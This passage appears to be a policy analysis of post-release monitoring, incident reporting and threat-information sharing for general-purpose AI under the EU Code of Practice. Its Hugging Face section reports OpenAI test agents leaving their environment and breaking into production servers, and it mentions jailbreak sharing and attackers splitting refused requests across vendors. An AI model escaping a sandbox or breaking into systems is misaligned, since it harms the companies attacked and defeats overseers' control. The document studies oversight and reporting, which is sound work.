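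A notice clause is hard to enforce because the signatory usually can't know when a customer has concealed an incident. The signatory could ask its largest customers for a short statement every three months, even if they have nothing to report. It could then at least tell customers that have looked for incidents and found none from those that have never looked.

### Cloud platforms in between

Many businesses access a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, so they may have little direct contact with its developer. Amazon said in its 2025 documentation that model developers had no access to customers' prompts and answers on Bedrock. Microsoft likewise told Azure customers that OpenAI could not see what they sent to its models. These promises help sell the service to hospitals and banks, but they deprive the developer of usage data and make customers more likely to take complaints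 to the cloud company.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all signed the Code, but its monitoring duties concern each signatory's own models. If a customer told Amazon that another company's model on Bedrock had given dangerous advice, the Code would not clearly require Amazon to tell the model's developer. The developer's agreement with the cloud company should therefore require it to forward such reports. The cloud company could remove the customer's name and still pass on the model version, the type of failure and the harm.

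EU law already requires distributors of medical devices to immediately forward complaints about suspected incidents to the manufacturer. A similar rule for cloud platforms would be a modest change, since the platform would not have to investigate anything itself.

### Why companies keep quiet

The software firm in the ambulance example has good reasons not to contact the signatory. An email saying "our tool missed a stroke" could become evidence in a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, allows courts to order companies to disclose relevant evidence. The signatory could also use the email to argue that the firm's instructions were at fault.

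Confidentiality is another obstacle. A call transcript contains a patient's medical details, and the firm's instructions to the model may be a trade secret. The signatory may also sell a competing product. The firm could avoid some of these problems by sending only a request number and a short description, provided the signatory still had the log and could lawfully open it.

Customers may also fear losing access to the model. If a firm's report revealed that it had broken the usage policy, the signatory could suspend the firm's account, and any tool the firm had built on the model would stop working that day. The firm could instead complain about the model through the AI Office's channel for downstream providers, but the signatory might then hear of the problem late or not at all.

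Companies can more easily justify not reporting an incident when they are unsure what to report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized the vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. A contract can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving examples from the customer's own business, such as an emergency call that the tool ranked too low.

A signatory could address customers' fear of suspension by promising not to punish them for anything they report promptly and honestly, except in cases of deliberate misuse or continuing danger. It could also promise to use reports only for safety, much as the Code restricts the use of independent evaluators' results. Otherwise, a customer might reasonably worry that the signatory's sales team would see its report.

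Liability is harder to deal with. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That position concerns model providers' reports to the authorities, so a contract would have to extend it to customers' reports. Even then, a court could consider the facts in the report.

Lawmakers could go further, but they would have to decide what reports should achieve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. Confidential reports encourage companies to be candid, which helps developers learn from mistakes, while public reports make it easier to hold companies responsible.

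One useful reform would be to require an authority that receives an Article 73 report to send the model's provider a summary without confidential details. The signatory would then learn of the ambulance case even if the software firm chose not to contact it. The authority might need to secure the evidence before sending the summary, because an early warning could also help the signatory prepare its defence.

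## Sharing threat information between developers and with authorities

An attacker banned by one developer may open an account with a competitor and be treated as an ordinary new customer. The Code commits signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it does not require them to warn each other. Developers exchange some warnings, mainly under a voluntary agreement between six American companies. The full agreement is not public, and the companies have published hardly anything about its results.

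### Why one company's logs are not enough

Some attackers already divide their work between different developers' models, like the platform for virus researchers that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Suppose someone misuses four developers' models, and each developer independently has a 30% chance of noticing. If the developers act alone, the chance that all four ban the attacker is below 1%. If any developer that notices warns the others, and they all act on the warning, the chance rises to 76%.

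Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If four developers each wrongly flag one innocent user in 1,000, someone who uses all four services has about a 0.4% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one of them. If the developers share that flag, the user could lose four accounts instead of one. A developer that receives a warning should therefore check its own logs before it bans anyone.

Warnings about flaws are less risky for users because the warnings don't have to name anyone. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so a developer can usefully test a competitor's finding on its own models.

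### What the Code says about cooperation

In the fifth recital of the European Commission's text, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The recital also mentions agreements to share information, but in connection with companies that build on the model and other stakeholders. None of the eleven example monitoring methods involves an exchange with competitors.

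Even so, a signatory may have to update its Model Report because of a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which may belong to a competitor. If the competitor keeps a near miss secret, the signatory cannot take it into account.

Authorities can also share information with developers. When signatories identify risks, Measure 2.1 requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and initiatives endorsed by the AI Office for this purpose. The AI Office could therefore warn every signatory about a flaw revealed in one company's incident report, but it does not appear to have a public procedure for doing so.

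### How the existing arrangements work

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may share three kinds of information:

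- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as details of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

These examples correspond to three of the Code's four specified systemic risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is missing, so it is unclear whether a member could use the agreement to warn others about a propaganda network.

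The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak, for example, Google could use the report to test its models, improve its classifiers or train a model to refuse similar requests, but not to make its products more attractive to customers.

There is little evidence that the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The 2026 paper adds that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but does not give the number of warnings or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not establish whether or how anyone enforces the agreement.

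According to the web commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about illicit distillation by Chinese competitors. Companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate on distillation, so sharing this information does not show that they would be equally open about their own models' failures.

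The Forum's members and the Code's signatories only partly overlap. Meta belongs to the Forum but has not signed the Code, while Mistral and xAI have signed at least the Safety and Security chapter but are not members. The Forum wants to admit other developers and is exploring exchanges with governments.

Developers also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about political posts in Kenya. A direct tip can be fast, but it reaches only one company and depends on investigators knowing whom to contact.

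Developers also learn about flaws from government institutes in Britain and the United States, which test models under agreements with developers and report what they find to the company concerned. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American institute had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. These findings helped other developers only if somebody shared them.

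The EU has had to negotiate for access to some models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model more quickly, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Computer security has a more developed system, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). American financial companies founded theirs in 1999. If a bank discovers an attack, it sends the centre technical details such as the attacker's network addresses. The centre's analysts can remove the bank's name and forward the warning to other members, often in a standard format that security software can read. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share the warning, from red (named individuals only) to clear (everyone).

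| Arrangement | Who sends what to whom | Confidentiality | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members send flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities to one another | Use only for safety and security | Six members, few published results |
| Direct tip | One developer's investigators alert another's | Whatever the two companies agree | Other developers learn nothing |
| Government institute | The developer gives access, the institute reports flaws | Agreement between the two | Other developers may not hear |
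| ISAC | Members alert a central team, which warns the rest | Sender can stay anonymous, labels limit onward sharing | Built for attacks on networks, not misuse of models |
| Incident report under the Code | The signatory informs the AI Office | EU rules on official secrecy | Covers serious incidents only |

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI developers would need a common way to describe a jailbreak. A network address used in attacks is the same for every bank that receives a warning about it, but a prompt may work on one version of a model and fail on the next. A useful warning would state the versions tested and how often the method worked.

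### Legal limits on sharing

The clearest difference between sharing information with other developers and reporting it to authorities is that competition law limits exchanges between developers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (not Article 101 of the AI Act) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or product plans, can by itself be a breach. Companies can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

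Of the Forum's three categories, dangerous capabilities are the most commercially sensitive to share. A developer that warns, "Our next model, due in March, can find software flaws on its own," tells its competitors both a release date and a selling point, whereas a working jailbreak reveals little about a company's commercial plans. To reveal less, the developer could leave out the date and the product, or the Forum's staff could combine several companies' findings before passing them on.

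Joint bans are also risky. Developers may tell each other why an account looks dangerous, but agreeing to refuse the same customer could amount to a boycott, so each company should make its own decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' lawyers helped define the agreement's scope over about a year, which suggests that they took such problems seriously.

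The GDPR's limits on usage monitoring, including those on data about crimes, also apply when developers warn each other about a banned user. They still apply if a code replaces the user's email address, because the code is meant to let another company recognise the same customer. The GDPR recognises preventing attacks on computer networks as a legitimate interest, which supports sharing data about cyber offence more than data about propaganda, for example. Developers can reduce the difficulty by sharing the technical pattern of the misuse first and identities only in serious cases.

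A company can share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing their legal protection, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to respect their confidentiality. National security and export rules could restrict sharing more, because instructions for an attack or a weapon may count as controlled technology that a company needs a licence to send abroad.

The Code is inconsistent about conflicts between its reporting requirements and national security laws. A signatory may redact its Model Report where national security laws that apply to it, including those of the United States, require it to. For incident reports, the Code mentions only redactions required by EU law. An American developer under a US secrecy order could therefore have to either break that order or depart from the Code.

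### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents gained access to 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The dates show how slowly the relevant information reached people outside OpenAI:

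- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises another alert, but staff let the test continue.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a technical report and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

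Other developers could have learned from the May escape before anyone suffered harm. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into three companies' systems during tests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions a hacking incident involving Meta's models. A warning from OpenAI might have led Anthropic and Meta to check their test environments. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one through the Forum, or whether it would have arrived in time.

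#### Which duties applied

OpenAI's duty to monitor models after release did not cover the model mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes it as an internal research model, and the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. If OpenAI had already placed the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the EU market, the company would have had to consider what the incident showed about that model's risks.

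The commitment to track and report serious incidents is broader because it applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's first recital says includes development before release. On this reading, OpenAI had promised to report the Hugging Face breach within five days of learning that its models were involved, even though the main model was unreleased. The escape in May looks more like a near miss, which has no reporting deadline.

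The AI Act's reporting duty may be narrower than the Code's. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. One could reasonably counter that Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, but it would be hard to derive a reporting deadline from a duty to assess risks. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents in pre-release tests, for instance through the Code or guidance on Article 55.

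#### Who knew, and when

According to 高, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public.

Both accounts could be partly true. A confidential report to the Commission does not automatically reach members of Parliament, who may well have had to rely on the blog. The officials also did not say how long before publication they had heard. Benifei's complaint is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI failed to inform the regulator, but it shows that when reporting is confidential, elected politicians depend on what companies choose to publish.

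Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. But in September, a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Independent researchers had made that incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

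News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the hijacked German wiki. TNW cites a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed that it had, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The spokesperson's confirmation is the stronger evidence, but the Commission did not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

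### When to tell the police about a user

The Code does not set a threshold for reporting a dangerous user to the police. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned a user's account in June 2025, about eight months before that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff had discussed contacting the police but decided against it. OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for reporting, which was then a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It later changed its criteria and said it would report the same account under the new ones.

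A company that sees only conversations will find it hard to establish that a threat is "imminent". Someone may describe an attack in detail months before carrying it out, and the developer may see nothing more after banning them. But without the imminence condition, developers would report many people to the police who were writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed officers can also endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

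In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. The crime must be likely but need not be imminent. As with the Act's rules on notices, it is uncertain whether this covers private chats with an AI model. A developer could reasonably apply the same standard anyway, if a trained person reviews each case before the company sends a name to the police.

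### Whether sharing should be compulsory

Governments have so far preferred voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common risk limits. Without a deadline, a company could send an alert months after an incident and still keep its promise.

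Arnold and Llerena argue for broader compulsory reporting to governments because a voluntary system discourages disclosure: the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. They also show how a narrow law can leave out important events. California, New York and Illinois require reports of four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies.

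Under one proposal, governments would pass what they learn about threats to those who can act on it, including vulnerable companies. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU authorities under suitable agreements.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would produce too many unimportant reports and discourage candour. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, and considers the voluntary channel better suited to near misses. Its members would have to do the extra reporting, so they have an interest in opposing it, but the concern about candour is plausible. Under the Code, a competitor's warning could start the reporting deadline by making a signatory aware that its model was involved in a serious incident, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to receive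 such warnings.

The May escape counts against that view because a voluntary agreement was already in place and the public still cannot tell whether anyone used it. A narrow duty would be easier to defend than a general one. A developer that found a serious flaw likely to affect other companies' models could be required to tell the AI Office, which would forward a summary without the developer's name. This would also reduce the competition problem, because the companies would not exchange the information directly. The AI Office would need secure systems and enough staff to forward warnings within days, and it would have to send them to developers outside the Code, such as Meta, whose models may share the flaw.

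## How monitoring signals change a risk assessment, and what signatories say they do

A competitor's warning, a user's complaint or an odd pattern in the logs is only useful if it can change what a company does with its model. The Code lays out the steps from such a signal to a new risk estimate and, if necessary, to the model's withdrawal. But the signatory itself judges when the evidence is strong enough to reopen the Model Report. In their public documents, the large signatories name many of the sources they use but say very little about how often a signal has changed an assessment.

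### From a signal to a new assessment

Most signals first warrant a closer look. Under Measure 1.2 in the European Commission's text, a signatory can respond to monitoring results by broadening or deepening its assessment, for example with a quick automated test. It can then revise its estimate of the harm's probability and severity, perhaps changing the probability from "unlikely" to "possible".

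Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. This standard does not require proof. The Measure's examples include a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

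Another example is when a condition the company wrote down in advance comes true. Measure 7.2 requires every Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A vague condition such as "significant new evidence of risk" leaves the company free to argue about whether any signal meets it, while a specific one such as "a novice completes this laboratory step with the model's help" leaves little room for argument. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk but have to define them beforehand, so they can't adjust them when a release is at stake.

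An update requires a full reassessment. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may reuse any part that is still appropriate, so a signal about biology doesn't have to lead to new tests of the model's hacking ability.

The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access. Those five days start when the company approves the update internally, not when the signal appears, so a slow internal review delays the AI Office's access. If the company deliberately changes the model, however, it must complete the reassessment before releasing the change.

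If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding. For example, the company could restrict the model to answering questions on certain topics only for verified laboratories. These remedies don't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

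One signal can also affect several models. A company may have skipped some work on a newer model because it was "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. If monitoring then shows that the older model's risks are not acceptable, the company has six months to find another model for the comparison or do the work it skipped.

### The six-monthly update

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, even if no signal has arrived. There are three exceptions:

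- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The first exception concerns the model, not its use. If criminals found a new use for an unchanged model, the scheduled update might not be due, and only the general duty in Measure 7.6 would require one. The company would have to notice the new use first, so it needs monitoring as well as scheduled updates.

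### A worked example: five signals about one laboratory step

Suppose a hypothetical signatory's Model Report states that its model gives novices little more help with dangerous microbiology than a search engine does. The company bases this on a trial in which most novices who used the model got stuck at the same laboratory step. The Report lists evidence that novices can get past this step with the model's help as a condition that would undermine its justification. Within a week, the company receives signals from three sources:

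- **A forum post.** An anonymous author who claims to have no training writes that the model solved the step for them. The post includes the prompts but no proof. It tells the company what to look for.
- **Three user reports.** Three people complain that the model gives detailed answers on this topic, and attach their conversations. The company now knows that the answers are real, though not that they are correct.
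- **A cluster in the logs.** Software groups 40 conversations about the step. This shows how many people asked and what the model told them, but not whether any of them went into a laboratory.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is one way to combine these signals:

new odds = old odds × factor for signal 1 × factor for signal 2 × ...

A factor of 2 means the signal is twice as likely to appear when the trial underestimated the model as when it did not. Suppose the company starts with a 5% probability that the trial underestimated the model (odds of 1 to 19) and assigns a factor of 2 to the post, 2 to each report and 5 to the cluster.

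Multiplying all the factors is valid only if the signals are independent. If the three users and the people in the cluster had all read the forum post and tried its prompts, the company would be counting one anonymous claim five times.

| What the company assumes | Combined factor | Probability that the trial was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five signals are independent | 80 | About 81% |
| The three reports came from readers of the post | 10 | About 34% |
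| The reports and the cluster all came from readers of the post | 2 | About 10% |

The dates and wording of the conversations help the company decide between these assumptions. Suppose 31 of the 40 conversations took place after the post and reused its prompts, but the other nine took place before it and came from accounts with no visible connection. If the company gives those nine a factor of 4 and ignores both the reports and the rest of the cluster, the combined factor is 8 and the probability is about 30%.

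The factors are guesses, and no one could make a good case for 2 over 3. But changing the assumption about where the signals came from moves the result from 10% to 81%, so it is worth taking a day to check.

A common origin makes the number of people weaker evidence, but the model still wrote those answers, so the company should have microbiologists read them. If the answers are wrong, the concern largely disappears, however many people shared the post. If they are correct and would get a novice past the step, they are the kind of evidence the company listed in its own Report.

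At that point the update is due. The forum post alone would not have been enough to require it, and it is debatable whether even the 30% estimate is, because the Code doesn't set a percentage for "reasonable grounds". The company would find it hard to justify waiting for a new trial with novices, which could take months. It can run the trial as part of the reassessment.

The company could also adjust a classifier the same day to block such questions. This would reduce the danger, but the company would probably still have to update its Report. It had argued in the old Report that the model could not help novices much, and it would now be arguing that a safeguard stops the model from helping them. It would need new evidence for this, including tests of how easily people can get around the classifier. If the classifier fails those tests, the company could restrict the topic to verified laboratories,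 and if that fails too, it would have to withdraw the model.

Companies can also undercount the evidence if the forum analyst, the support team and the log team each dismiss the signal they see. At least one person who assesses systemic risk needs to see all the signals together.

### Near misses in a serious incident report

Suppose the company decides the signals are too weak, and a month later someone becomes seriously ill after following the model's instructions. Once the company learns its model was involved, it has 15 days to send an initial report. Measure 9.2 requires it to report any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably assume are connected to the incident, including data on near misses.

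Measure 9.3 lets the company leave these patterns out of the initial report and add them later, along with its analysis of the root cause. It must send further information as it becomes available, at least every four weeks, and a final report no later than 60 days after resolving the incident. The AI Office might therefore learn only weeks or months later that the company had seen the forum post, the complaints and the cluster. Disclosing the pattern at once would be better, because the AI Office could then ask other developers whether they have seen the same thing, but the company has some reason to wait, since the pattern shows that it had a warning.

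### What the large signatories say they do

The closest public match to these rules is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It says OpenAI may detect incidents through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, and activity on or off its platform. It also commits OpenAI to updating a Model Report if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds.

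OpenAI's version of the six-monthly rule is looser than the Code's. Every six months, the company will "determine whether to update" the report, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code requires an update if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed at all. If OpenAI gave a model a new tool without making it more capable, the Code would require an update, but OpenAI's wording might not. The full Framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office could be stricter than the summary.

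Monitoring matters most in OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation. The company believes monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release, and it describes its approach as exploratory. Its summary sets out three capability tiers for each of the other specified risks but none for manipulation, so OpenAI would have no clear threshold for judging a signal about manipulation.

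Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses weaker language, saying that risk assessments and safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated" as a result of monitoring. Google may also treat the added risk from its own model as low if competitors offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. A monitoring signal could therefore raise Google's risk estimate less if a competitor's model was equally dangerous than if Google's model were unique.

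Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft checks its most advanced models at least every six months, using benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. The results determine which models get a deeper assessment. A benchmark of general reasoning could easily miss the problem in the microbiology example. Microsoft also repeats a deeper assessment if a released model's risk profile changes materially, but its examples are of fine-tuning (further training of the model), not reports from users.

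Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said in December 2025 serves to meet a Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". Under the August 2026 version of the voluntary policy, as quoted by the archive ConductAtlas, Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers with data from monitoring, incidents, bug bounties and attacks by testers. This describes how signals change the safeguards, not how they change the risk estimate.

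Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* relies on pre-release tests to determine whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Amazon also says in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it looks for abuse on its cloud through automated monitoring, human monitoring and outside reports, and that it invests in bug bounties. These methods concern the cloud platform and security in general, so they may reveal little about Amazon's own models.

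The table draws on these documents, Anthropic's transparency page, Google's report on its monitoring after launch (Google, 2026), and the reporting pages of Mistral and xAI. "Not stated" means that the discussion of risk assessment and safeguards in the company's main document does not mention the source. "Not assessed" means no conclusion either way.

| Company | Usage data | Reports from users or others | Bug bounties | Public sources |
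|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Press, activity off the platform |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social media |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Research literature, incident monitoring |
| Amazon | Yes, on its cloud | Yes, on its cloud | Yes, for security | Not assessed |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Yes | Not assessed | Not assessed |
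| xAI | Not assessed | Yes | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Companies can use a source without saying that they do. All three "not stated" entries concern a source that the company has used in some form. OpenAI pays for jailbreaks on biological topics, Microsoft has a bounty for security flaws in Copilot, and Anthropic matched posts on X with text from Claude. A company can also name a source that hardly anyone there looks at.

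### Independent assessments

Outside reviews of these frameworks have focused more on thresholds and governance than on monitoring. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth". It found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Of these, clear decision-making authority matters most after release, because someone has to be able to withdraw a profitable product.

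A review of Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reported finding no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The April 2026 version of the Frontier Safety Framework makes some progress by mentioning detecting, responding to and reporting incidents, though only in general terms.

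Researchers have also given this stage less attention than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a broad review published in 2026, left out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable. METR's template for a Framework has separate sections on monitoring after release and on updating Model Reports. OpenAI's summary has a section on updating reports, but neither it nor Google's or Microsoft's framework has one devoted to monitoring, so readers have to piece together each company's approach from scattered sentences.

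### What the public can verify

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, apart from any national security redactions. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to state which signals the company received or why it dismissed any of them.

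Companies also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. OpenAI and Anthropic release theirs when they launch a model, so the cards mostly describe what the company knew before the public started using it. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful for monitoring after release. The company says it publishes one every three to six months, explains in it whether development and deployment should continue, and has outside parties review it. But the reports are part of a voluntary policy that Anthropic can change and has changed often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from February to May 2026.

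Outsiders can check whether a reporting form works, whether a published jailbreak still succeeds and when a company last revised its Framework. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But outsiders cannot check whether a company has missed an update that was due. If newspapers reported a dangerous jailbreak in March and the company had published nothing new by September, the company might have found that the jailbreak did not matter, sent an update only to the AI Office, or done nothing.

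This would be much easier to judge if each summary included how many signals led to a closer look, how many of those led to a full reassessment, and how long the reassessments took. These figures would not help attackers. A company that reported 200 closer looks and no reassessments in a year might have a very safe model or a very high threshold for reassessment, and the AI Office could use the full reports to find out which.
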